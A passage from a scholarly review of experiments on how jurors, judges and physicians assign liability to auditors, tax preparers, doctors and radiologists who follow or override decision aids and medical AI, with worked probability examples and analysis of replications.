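Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, separated these possibilities, again with American trial judges. The aid in their case supported analytical procedures, in which an auditor compares figures that should move together, such as sales and stock, and looks for an explanation when they do not. The researchers proposed that once practitioners have developed such a tool, jurists may treat it as "an indicant of normative auditor behavior". They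 therefore predicted that judges would find an auditor who fully used the aid less liable than one who had no aid, and an auditor who used it incompletely more liable.

The judges did assess liability more harshly after incomplete use of the aid, but full use did not protect the auditor when the aid had failed to isolate the error. Norm theory can accommodate this asymmetry, as it can the one in the verdicts on the missed brain bleed, because an auditor who used the aid fully did nothing unusual that people could imagine undoing.

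However, using an aid incompletely is not quite the same as overriding it. An auditor who leaves out part of a procedure may simply look lazy, so harsh judgments of that auditor do not show that judges would be equally harsh towards one who ran the whole aid, considered its answer and had reasons to reject it.

### How much an aid's reliability matters

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked actual jurors to respond to a hypothetical lawsuit over an audit failure. Across versions of the case, the auditor had overridden a decision aid's recommendation, relied on it, or worked without the aid. The researchers also varied the aid's reliability and measured how much responsibility for the failure jurors attributed to the auditor.

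When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for not using it at all. They held the auditor less responsible for relying on it, even though its recommendation had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, jurors' judgments barely depended on what the auditor had done with it.

Jurors who care only about information would respond in much the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five sets of accounts like these contains a serious error. Suppose also that an aid is right equally often about sound accounts and faulty ones. If it is right 90% of the time and it warns of an error, the chance that there is one is

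(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Chance that the accounts contain an error | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20% | 20% |
| The aid warns of an error | 69% | 27% |
| The aid finds no error | 3% | 14% |

An auditor who approves the accounts against the better aid's warning takes a 69% risk of being wrong, compared with 3% when the aid supports approval. If jurors blame auditors according to the risk they knowingly took, they should penalize overriding the better aid heavily and give some protection for following it. The weaker aid changes the risk only a little in either direction, so it should affect blame less. Lowe and colleagues found roughly this pattern, and this explanation doesn't require jurors to imagine what would have happened if the auditor had followed the aid.

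Norm theory partly explains why a tool's reliability affects how people judge an auditor who overrides it. People expect an auditor to follow a tool that is nearly always right, but not a poor one. Reliability therefore changes both what people expect the auditor to do and the risk of overriding the tool, and an experiment that varies only reliability can't separate these effects.

The lack of any effect from the unreliable aid is harder to explain. Kahneman and Miller held that people cannot disregard an alternative once it has come to mind, even when they know it should not count. If so, jurors who learn that an auditor overrode a poor aid, and that the accounts were indeed wrong, should still penalize the auditor somewhat, because following the aid is an obvious alternative. Since they imposed hardly any penalty, thinking of the alternative was apparently not enough to raise blame. Jurors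 may also have needed a reason to think the auditor should have followed the aid.

The result was different for tax practitioners. In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus gave 226 qualified jurors a hypothetical lawsuit against a tax practitioner accused of negligence. Jurors found the practitioner less liable when the practitioner had followed a decision aid's recommendation and more liable when the practitioner had overridden it, regardless of the aid's reliability.

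This is closer to what Kahneman and Miller would expect, because even a poor aid affected the verdict on the person using it. The same result would also follow if jurors paid little attention to what they read about reliability. Many people probably think the rules determine the correct answer on a tax return, and may assume that a tax program has the rules built in. Auditors have to judge whether something is wrong in a company's books, and there is no such obvious answer to look up. Labels could also explain some of the difference, since an aid called unreliable in one experiment might be good enough to deserve attention in another.

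Rufus also found that jurors were more likely to assess damages against a large firm. A firm's size is weak evidence of whether its employee handled one return carefully, so damages can reflect more than the conduct jurors are judging.

### Physicians who defied a computer

In medicine, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, found that decision aids protected physicians and brought no penalty. In a small first experiment, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who had made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computer decision aid. All of them rated the quality of the decision and how likely they would be to recommend the doctor. Those who read about an incorrect diagnosis also rated negligence and the likelihood of suing.

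When the doctor used the aid, participants rated a bad outcome less negatively and a good outcome less positively. Norm theory might explain this if people regard following a computer's advice as routine, since routine conduct should provoke milder reactions whether things turn out well or badly. A simpler reading is that people divide responsibility between the doctor and the machine, and so give the doctor less credit as well as less blame.

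The second experiment had 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates, and every scenario ended badly. The doctor agreed with the aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or had no aid. Participants rated the doctor's fault and competence, and said whether decision aids were appropriate in medicine. They found less fault with a doctor who agreed with the aid or deferred to it. They found roughly as much fault with a doctor who defied the aid as with one who had none.

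The doctor who gave way to the computer is an especially useful case because he had an opinion of his own and dropped it, and the patient suffered. It is easy to think "if only he had trusted himself", since he had already taken the first step towards the better course if his opinion was right. According to norm theory, this should have made his decision more mutable than simple agreement, so the aid should have protected him less from blame. Yet it reduced his perceived fault too. People may have excused him because he did what a careful doctor is supposed to do, whether or not they could imagine him doing otherwise.

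It is just as hard to explain why participants did not penalize the doctor for defying the aid. An account based on information predicts a penalty, because he had advice against his decision and the doctor without an aid did not. Norm theory also predicts one if following the aid was the expected course. Perhaps participants considered a doctor's own judgment the normal basis for a diagnosis, and so saw both doctors as doing the same thing.

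Participants may instead have wanted to see that somebody or something had supported the decision. A doctor who follows the aid has that support, while one who defies it or works alone does not. This would produce the pattern that Pezzo and Pezzo found. The advantage would then come from having a second opinion on one's side, and a colleague who agreed might serve as well as a computer.

The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted the undergraduates' harsher responses.

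### A tool that nobody opened

In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021) tested whether the mere availability of a tool raises the standard for a professional who doesn't consult it. In their first experiment, participants read about a diagnosis by a physician or a car mechanic. Half learned that a computerized diagnostic aid had been available but that nobody had consulted it, while the others read nothing about an aid.

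Not consulting the aid had no significant effect on how competent participants judged the physician to be, whether the diagnosis turned out well or badly. After a bad outcome, they judged a mechanic who had not consulted the aid more competent than one who had. Participants judged the mechanic more negligent than the physician overall, so this result does not reflect general leniency towards mechanics.

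The second experiment used only bad outcomes. To make the case for the aid as strong as possible, it gave participants accuracy figures showing that the aid was better than the physician. Some participants read that the physician did not consult the aid because he or she distrusted it, and others read that the physician already knew what it would say. Neither group rated the physician lower than a physician for whom no aid was mentioned, but participants rated the distrustful physician lower than the one who presumed to know the answer.

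These results are a problem for any theory in which a good tool automatically sets the expected course. The participants knew that the physician had not used an available tool that was better at diagnosis than the physician, and that the diagnosis was wrong. They could easily have thought "if only the doctor had checked." But they had no specific recommendation that the physician had rejected, so they could not be sure that checking would have helped. The third premise of the norm-theory argument requires a better outcome as well as an alternative act.

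The difference between the two reasons is more surprising. The physician who claimed to know what the aid would recommend did no more checking than the distrustful one, and was overconfident if the aid would have recommended something else. But that physician's attitude implied respect for the aid. Participants may have been judging the physician's character as much as the decision. If so, part of any penalty for overriding could be a reaction to apparent arrogance.

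Pezzo and colleagues also found high ratings for a physician who followed the aid's advice and low ratings for one who consulted the aid but ignored its advice. A physician who worries about blame and expects to disagree with the aid could therefore have a reason not to consult it. That would be bad for patients if the aid is often right, because a second opinion could change the treatment only when the physician and the aid disagree.

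### A filmed trial about appendicitis

Most of these experiments asked people to react to a short description. For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to a national sample of 1,000 jury-eligible adults, and 655 returned usable answers.

The trial concerned a patient with possible appendicitis. The decision aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for signs of the disease. In some versions the patient's symptoms warranted a score of 7, which indicates probable appendicitis, and in others a score of 4, which does not fit the diagnosis. The versions also differed in whether the physician used the score and whether he decided in line with it. These three features made eight versions, all with the same bad outcome. Jurors said whether the physician had met the standard of care, the level of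 care the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. If they thought he had not, they rated the punishment he deserved on a ten-point scale.

The design avoids much of the problem that a correct warning gives a professional extra information. A physician who never calculates an Alvarado score can still see the symptoms that go into it. Comparing him with a physician who calculated the score and made the same decision comes close to testing whether an explicit recommendation matters beyond the evidence behind it. The score adds some information by combining the symptoms and interpreting the total, but much less than an AI system that detects a bleed the radiologist has overlooked.

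In the 2006 conference abstract, the researchers reported that the aid's recommendation affected verdicts. Jurors were significantly more likely to find that the physician had failed to meet the standard of care if he had used the aid and ignored a high score. The researchers advised physicians who use a decision aid to heed it.

*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), the journal article, appears to describe the same experiment but reports a different result. Jurors were more likely to side with a physician whose recommendation matched the symptoms (an operation when there were many, none when there were few) than with one who did the opposite. Whether the physician had used the aid made no difference to the verdict. The researchers now presented this as good news for physicians who feared that using an aid would hurt their chances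 in court.

The two accounts might be compatible if "no influence" refers only to the average over all versions, since an effect confined to high scores could disappear in that average. But the article's conclusion makes no exception for a physician who goes against a high score. Because the article is the fuller and later account, its result deserves more weight, and the earlier effect on verdicts is best treated as unconfirmed. The jurors seem to have considered whether the decision suited the patient's symptoms, whether or not a score summarized them.

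In the 2006 abstract, 249 of the 655 jurors (38%) found that the physician had not met the standard of care. These jurors punished him especially harshly if he had used the aid and then defied it, whether it had recommended for or against an operation. The article also reports heavier punishment for defying the aid than for following it.

In 2006 the researchers attributed this effect to harsh punishment of physicians who defied the aid, but in 2008 they concluded that complying had given physicians "a measure of protection". Only a comparison with the punishment of physicians who used no aid could show which description is right.

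The comparison also excludes jurors who thought the physician had done nothing wrong. Jurors who condemn a physician for a decision that suited the symptoms are probably harsh. If so, the physicians who followed the aid faced harsher jurors and still received lighter punishment, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

### Why punishment may move when verdicts do not

Gilbertson and Herron found a similar split in an auditing case where nobody overrode a recommendation. Auditors had failed to find fraudulent sales invoices, and the plaintiffs alleged that the auditors had checked too few. The auditors had used statistical sampling in one version of the case and their own judgment in the other.

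The participants were 41 business students and 81 jurors whose civil cases had settled just before trial. The jurors filled in the questionnaire while they waited for their day's pay. The sampling method did not change how likely participants were to find the auditors negligent, but participants awarded significantly higher damages when the auditors had used their own judgment.

Gilbertson and Herron predicted that auditors who used their own judgment would be found negligent more often and would face higher damages, but only the prediction about damages held. They reasoned from the story model of jury decisions, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it. In particular, jurors look for a point at which the defendant chose to depart from ordinary care. An auditor who decides how many invoices to check has plainly made a choice, whereas a choice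 is harder to see in a number that comes from a statistical method. Overriding a decision aid is also a clear choice, because the professional considered the recommendation and decided against it. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore easily say where things went wrong.

In earlier research, jurors who doubted a defendant's liability reduced the award. A yes-or-no verdict hides such doubts because a juror who is barely convinced gives the same answer as one who is certain. An amount of money or a ten-point scale can reveal these doubts. This may be why jurors in the appendicitis case punished the physician more heavily for defying the decision aid but did not find against the physician more often.

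The auditors had examined 1% of the invoices. Participants who found them negligent would have changed their minds only if the auditors had examined over 17%. Jurors can evidently bring their own standard to a trial, and they might have kept it even if a tool had recommended checking 1%.

### Comparing penalty and protection

The table compares each result with the no-aid baseline. It omits the study by Jennings and colleagues because their finding that judges relied on guidance does not separate the two effects.

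| Experiment | Who judged | Penalty for overriding | Protection from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | US trial judges | Yes, for incomplete use | No |
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Jurors | Yes | Yes |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | Jurors | Virtually none | Virtually none |
| Rufus | 226 jurors | Yes | Yes |
| Pezzo and Pezzo, second experiment | 320 students | No | Yes |
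| Arkes and colleagues (2008), verdict | Mock jurors | No | No |
| Arkes and colleagues (2008), punishment | Mock jurors who found against the physician | Unclear: more punishment than for following | Unclear: less punishment than for overriding |

The penalty for overriding an aid appears in auditing and tax work, at least when the aid is good, but not in the medical verdicts and ratings of fault. The use of verdicts in some studies and ratings in others cannot fully explain this difference, because Pezzo and Pezzo used ratings and still found no penalty.

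The early auditing research concerned decision aids that firms had adopted to show that their work met a standard, so overriding one looks like a breach of the firm's own policy. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program, by contrast, may have made no commitment to follow it. If this difference matters, a hospital could create a penalty for overriding AI by writing a policy that tells its staff to follow it.

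People may also expect more independence from doctors. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow asked students to imagine being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. The students thought less of a physician who used the aid. A physician who defies a computer might regain some of this esteem, which could cancel a penalty for defying it. This would not explain why following the aid reduced fault, unless people can consider a doctor less capable for needing help and still excuse the resulting mistake.

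The type of task seems to matter in auditing. In two experiments, *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* found that relying on technology increased liability only when the task was subjective and the auditors had missed fraud by the company's managers. Jurors apparently expect a person to notice signs of deception, and so see an auditor who leaves this to a machine as departing from the norm. However, following the aid protected doctors even though diagnosis also requires judgment.

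A tool may sometimes protect its user by seeming impartial. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* found that an accounting firm's apparent closeness to its client affected jurors' liability judgments less when AI, rather than a human auditor, had performed the audit procedures. This protection may be specific to auditing, because physicians have no client whose accounts they might help conceal.

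How suspicious a case looks beforehand could also matter. In the invented example above, only 20% of accounts contained an error, and a warning from the better aid raised the risk by 49 points while a clean result lowered it by 17. If 80% had contained an error, a warning would raise the risk by 17 points and a clean result would lower it by 49. Jurors who respond to risk should therefore penalize ignoring a warning most when the case had looked harmless, and a clean result should protect the professional most when the case had looked serious. A patient with obvious symptoms already looks serious, so an ignored warning adds little to what the doctor should have feared. Experimenters could test this by varying the symptoms while holding the aid's accuracy constant.

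Some of the disagreement may be due to chance or to the habits of a few research groups. Philip Reckers co-wrote all three early auditing papers, and the medical results come mainly from two teams. No two experiments in the table used the same profession, kind of aid and measure, so none replicates another.

Expectations about technology have also changed since these experiments. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020) reports an experiment in which 800 people eligible for jury service judged auditors who had either tested a sample of transactions or used software to analyse all of them. When the auditors had given the company's internal controls a clean report, jurors judged them more negligent for sampling than for using the software. When the auditors had reported that the controls were inadequate, the method made no difference. Sampling was the traditional technique and the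 one auditing standards described. If jurors now hold it against an auditor, then in at least some cases they judge auditors who work without an aid more harshly than they used to, and a new version of the 1990s experiments might for that reason alone find a smaller penalty for overriding one.

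## Mock-jury experiments with medical AI

Since 2020, researchers have run experiments of this kind with AI systems in place of scoring rules and firms' guidance. A patient is harmed in every case, and each participant judges the doctor individually in an online survey. Some cases involve a drug dose, where the AI's recommendation can match or contradict the profession's standard. Others involve a scan on which the AI may or may not flag an abnormality.

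### Two norms for one dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults with the case of a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses Oncology-AI, which has all the relevant regulatory approvals, to recommend a chemotherapy dose. Depending on the version of the case, it recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower rating means a greater risk of liability.

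When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants rated following it at 5.77 and overriding it at 3.87. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, five times the usual amount, the ratings were 5.09 for following and 4.55 for overriding. A physician who rejected the nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose was therefore rated slightly lower than one who followed it. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally favours standard care.

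Two norms apply to this physician, the profession's standard dose and the AI's recommendation. Overriding the AI when it recommends the standard dose breaks both norms, but when it recommends the nonstandard dose, the physician has to break one of them. Sorting the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effects of the two norms.

| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose | Cost of going against the AI |
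|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| Cost of going against the profession | 0.68 | 0.68 | |

Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both" and report it as an interaction between the recommendation and the decision. Arranged by dose, it is simply two costs that add up. With a = 1 if the AI recommended the dose given and s = 1 if that dose was standard (and 0 otherwise), the four averages fit

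rating = 3.87 + 1.22a + 0.68s.

A recommendation to give five times the normal dose influenced participants as much as a recommendation to give the normal dose. If an AI's advice mattered only because it reminded people what doctors normally do, the recommendation for the higher dose should have had little influence. Participants may have treated the AI's advice as a standard in its own right, or as evidence about which dose suited the patient. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

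Participants also rated whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and their answers followed the same pattern. This suggests that a recommendation can change people's view of the descriptive norm, as the first premise of the norm-theory argument requires. However, participants already knew about the harm. Those who thought the decision was unreasonable could have inferred that few physicians would make it.

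Average ratings can hide a split between people who care only about the AI's advice and people who care only about standard care. Tobia and colleagues reject this possibility because the ratings in each version had one peak instead of two, and because 77% of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important. The second reason is better, because individual ratings varied so widely that two groups could easily have blended into a single peak.

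Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, 693 failed comprehension questions about the case. Tobia and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,356 people, of whom 761 had read about a physician who followed the AI and 595 about one who overrode it. If similar numbers started each version, more people misunderstood the versions with an override, perhaps because they expected the physician to follow the AI's advice or because those versions were harder to read. The results were much the same with everyone included.

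Tobia and colleagues treat the advice as correct whenever the physician overrode it and harm followed. That inference is less certain for a dose than for a scan, because harm from 900 mg does not mean that 4,500 mg would have been safe. Participants may still have assumed that the rejected dose would have worked.

The experiment had no version without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 1.22-point difference is a penalty for overriding the AI and how much is protection from following it. Tobia and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide whether a hospital should introduce AI.

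### The same case in the United States and Germany

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany, a civil-law country. German courts decide malpractice cases without lay juries and routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the physician was at fault. The researchers therefore asked German physicians to judge the case as experts and, for comparison, German adults to judge it as jurors. They collected the lay answers in 2023 and the physicians' answers in 2023 and 2024.

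The table gives the average ratings, with the original US figures in the first row.

| Participants | Standard dose, as the AI recommended | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, as the AI recommended | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
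| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American pattern has held up over time. The four versions came out in the same order, and the two penalties were again additive. But the penalty for going against the AI fell from 1.22 points to 0.42, and the penalty for going against the profession fell from 0.68 to 0.29. The replication supports the direction of the original effect but suggests that its size was overestimated or has since shrunk.

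Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI recommendations would strengthen as AI became more common. The smaller effect in 2023 does not support that prediction, but it does not refute it either, because the replication recruited people through a different company and worded the rating question differently.

Going against the AI lowered German adults' ratings by only 0.19 points on average, and going against standard care lowered them by 0.33. For German physicians, the reductions were 0.50 and 0.22, respectively. Norm theory gave reason to expect that insiders would find an override less strange than outsiders do, because they can remember overrides that ended well. These physicians were more lenient overall than either lay group, but no more tolerant of overrides. That may be because the tool was fictional, so they had no memories of using it.

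Tacconelli and colleagues say that "follow both" also describes the physicians' judgments, but the evidence for this is weak. Whether the fictional physician had followed the AI significantly affected the physicians' ratings, but whether the dose was standard did not. They also rated following nonstandard advice as highly as following standard advice. A simpler explanation, that the physicians mainly considered whether their colleague had followed the AI, fits the ratings about as well.

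The researchers described following and overriding nonstandard advice as "equivalent", having decided in advance to apply that term to any difference below half a standard deviation. For the German physicians, that was roughly 0.7 points, and the data were compatible with a difference of up to 0.67 in favour of following. Physicians, who would advise a German court, could therefore still moderately penalise a colleague for overriding nonstandard advice.

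Nearly all the averages in the table are above 4, the midpoint of the scale. In 2023, American participants on average rated even the physician who broke both norms as reasonable. A lower rating makes liability more likely, but the ratings do not measure how many participants would have found the physician liable.

### Missed scans with and without AI

Bernstein and his colleagues' 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* included a radiologist who worked without AI. Participants answered one question, quoted by 2 Minute Medicine: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the patient or the patient's family.

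In one scenario, with 652 participants, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. In the other, with 682, the radiologist missed a lung cancer on a CT scan and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each scenario. One version had no AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI made that kind of mistake. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who found the radiologist liable in each version.

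| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |

The version without AI makes it possible to separate the penalty from the protection. The differences for participants who read nothing about error rates are as follows.

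| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for overriding | 72.9 − 56.3 = 16.6 points | 78.7 − 65.2 = 13.5 points |
| Protection from following | 56.3 − 50.0 = 6.3 points | 65.2 − 63.5 = 1.7 points |

The penalty is unlikely to be due to chance in either scenario (p = 0.01 for the bleed and p = 0.04 for the cancer). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI's flag had no effect on verdicts. The protection is not distinguishable from zero in either scenario (p = 0.33 and p = 0.77).

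Following the AI may still give some protection, since each version had only about 130 participants and the estimates are imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for protection runs from about −6 to 18 points in the bleed scenario and from about −10 to 13 in the cancer scenario. Averaged over both scenarios, the penalty is about 15 points (95% interval 7 to 23) and the protection about 4 points (−4 to 12).

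The data also do not establish that the penalty is larger than the protection, although norm theory offers a reason why it would be. In the bleed scenario the penalty exceeds the protection by 10.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points. The margin is this wide because any error in the figure for no AI shifts the penalty and the protection in opposite directions. Averaging the two scenarios reduces the margin but does not settle the question. A larger experiment would need to put extra participants in the version without AI, since the whole comparison depends on it.

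The result still differs from Pezzo and Pezzo's earlier finding that following a computer aid protected doctors, while defying it brought no penalty. One difference is that the doctors in Pezzo and Pezzo's scenarios ignored an opinion on a diagnosis, whereas the radiologist here ignored the detection of a bleed that was really in the image. Participants who know that a machine detected the bleed may find it harder to believe that a competent radiologist could miss it.

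Every mistake in these two scenarios is a missed finding. Neither includes a radiologist who follows a false alarm to a bad outcome, though this could easily happen in the stroke case. If the AI wrongly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees, the emergency team may withhold a clot-dissolving drug that the patient needed. A jury might excuse the radiologist for heeding the warning or blame them for reporting a bleed that was not there. Until someone tests this, the advice to avoid liability by agreeing with the AI rests only on evidence about missed findings.

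Radiologists may take that advice anyway. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that Bernstein told Axios he worries about "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order follow-up scans and examinations that patients may not need. Following every flag would avoid the penalty found in the experiment, but patients would bear much of the burden.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

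The two error rates in the experiment are easy to misunderstand. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are normal, and the false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that are abnormal. The invented set of 1,000 scans below matches the rates participants read about.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flags the scan | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The AI clears the scan | 9 | 891 | 900 |
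| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The false discovery rate is 50/100, or 50%, and the false omission rate is 9/900, or 1%. Both differ from the AI's overall error rate, which is 59 in 1,000 scans, or 5.9%. The false omission rate also differs from the share of bleeds the AI misses, which is 9 of 59, or about 15%. Because most patients in this example have no bleed, a tool can read about 94% of scans correctly even though half of its alarms are false.

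In the bleed scenario, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share who found the radiologist liable for overriding a flag from 72.9% to 48.8%. This was not significantly different from the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants about its 1% false omission rate reduced the share who found the radiologist liable from 50.0% to 34.0%.

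For the lung cancer, the same disclosures reduced liability by only 5.6 points after an override and 7.1 points when the AI had also missed the cancer. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in groups this small. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have reacted to the different conditions or to how severe the outcomes seemed. The experiment did not test this, so a defence lawyer can't assume that disclosing an error rate will help as much in one case as in another.

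Disclosure also changes the conclusion about whether agreeing with the AI protects the radiologist. When participants knew that the AI rarely cleared an abnormal scan, 34.0% found the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI also missed, 22.3 percentage points lower than when no AI was used. The same rough calculation as before gives an interval of about 10 to 34 points, so this protection is probably real. The corresponding 8.8-point difference for the cancer could be due to chance. Jurors in Lowe and colleagues' auditing study had behaved similarly, judging an auditor more leniently for relying on an aid they knew to be good and largely disregarding a poor one.

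Bernstein attributes the effect of disclosure to inflated beliefs about AI. He told Brown University that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with radiologists once they learn otherwise. This explanation is plausible for the false discovery rate, which makes the AI's flag look less trustworthy, but less convincing for the false omission rate. Participants given the latter already knew that the AI had missed this bleed, and a rate of 1% makes the tool look very good at clearing scans. They may have concluded that a bleed such a tool missed must have been hard to see.

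The researchers also offer a more general explanation, that hearing about a machine's errors reminds jurors that radiologists make errors too. If that is right, even an irrelevant error rate should help the defence. An experimenter could test this by telling participants the AI's false omission rate in a case where it had flagged the scan.

In the bleed scenario, participants who were told that the AI had a 50% false discovery rate judged a radiologist who cleared a flagged scan no more harshly than one who cleared the scan without AI. Jurors who considered only risk should have been harsher. In the invented scans, 5.9% of all patients have a bleed, compared with 50% of those whose scans the AI flags, so a flag is a serious warning even though it is wrong half the time. Participants may have taken "50%" to mean a coin toss, which would make the flag seem worthless.

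Disclosing error rates may not always favour the radiologist, because the experiment tested only one value of each rate. If only 5% of flags were false alarms, telling jurors so might make them judge a radiologist more harshly for overriding one. A plaintiff's lawyer could also describe the same tool more favourably. In the invented example, the AI whose flags are wrong half the time finds 50 of the 59 bleeds and classifies 94% of scans correctly. No participant heard both descriptions, although a jury probably would if each side called an expert.

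### Reading the scan once or twice

In the 2026 *Nature Health* study of the missed brain bleed, Bernstein's group varied how the radiologist worked with the AI, which correctly flagged the bleed in both versions. In one version, the radiologist saw the flag, read the scan once and reported no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, read it again after seeing the flag, and also reported no bleed.

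According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) against the one who read it both before and after seeing the AI's flag. A difference of nearly 22 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002). Penn State also reports that fewer participants sided against the radiologist who read the scan twice. One sentence in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) states the opposite, but the counts later in that article agree with the paper.

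The figure for the single reading is close to the 72.9% in the 2025 experiment, so the group has found similar blame for this override twice. The study had no version without AI, so Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, compares the 52.9% for reading twice with the earlier 56.3% for no AI. This suggests that reading twice removed the penalty altogether. The comparison is reasonable because the case was the same, but the two samples were recruited at different times.

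Both radiologists overrode the same correct AI warning and caused the same injury, yet participants judged them very differently. Neither the information in the warning nor the decision to depart from it can explain the difference, since both radiologists had the same information and made the same decision. How much the AI's warning contributes to blame evidently depends on what else the radiologist did.

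Carey suggests that reading the scan once may look like "passive deference to the machine", but this cannot be quite right, because the radiologist who read once disagreed with the machine. Participants may instead have thought that this radiologist gave the scan too little attention, while the one who read it twice had looked carefully both times. Or a radiologist who has already formed an opinion may seem to be standing by it rather than departing from the AI's.

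The experiment changed two things at once: the number of readings and whether the radiologist reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's result. The researchers acknowledge this, saying that an interpretation given before the AI's result may be enough to reduce blame. A further version could separate the two by having the radiologist read the scan twice after the flag. If that reduced blame just as much, effort would be the likelier explanation. Otherwise, the independent first opinion would matter more.

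The instructions may have affected how participants used the flag. AJMC reports that participants first read that radiologists must use "the level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists". This refers to a descriptive norm without stating it. Most laypeople do not know whether radiologists ordinarily read a scan before or after consulting AI, so participants had to infer the norm from the case itself. A participant who read about two readings might have taken them as a sign of thoroughness, but would not have known that other participants read about only one.

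Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that each practice would have to weigh for itself the extra time needed to read scans twice against the lower risk of liability. He also said that an AI's mistake can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone, which is another reason to have them read the scan first. The study does not show whether reading twice would lower liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

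Carey describes how Virtual Radiologic, a US radiology company, already runs its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and may send it back, but the first radiologist decides whether to change the report. A radiologist who keeps to a wrong report under this system may have overruled a colleague as well as the AI. Jurors might find that harder to forgive than the error in the experiment, where the radiologist read the images twice and overruled only the AI.

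### From individual answers to a jury's verdict

All of these figures come from people who read a short text and answered alone. A jury has to agree on a verdict, or at least reach the majority that the law requires, and discussion could enlarge the differences between versions. As a simplification, suppose that 12 jurors decide independently and the majority wins. If each has a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, as in the bleed scenario without AI, the patient has a majority in about 56% of juries. If the chance is 72.9%, as when the AI flagged the bleed, the patient has a majority in about 92%, so a 17-point difference between individuals becomes a 36-point difference between juries.

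In Prentice and Koehler's malpractice experiment, unconventional treatment raised the share of individual jurors who found the doctor negligent by about 16 percentage points, and the share of juries that did so by 26.

Discussion among jurors could also weaken the effect of AI. One juror who works with error-prone software might remind the others that machines raise false alarms, much as the researchers did by disclosing the false discovery rate. Jurors would also hear expert witnesses argue about whether the bleed was visible and how radiologists normally use the tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer, who worked on the chemotherapy experiments, told Relias Media that liability depends on expert testimony and how jurors interact at trial, as well as on attitudes to AI.

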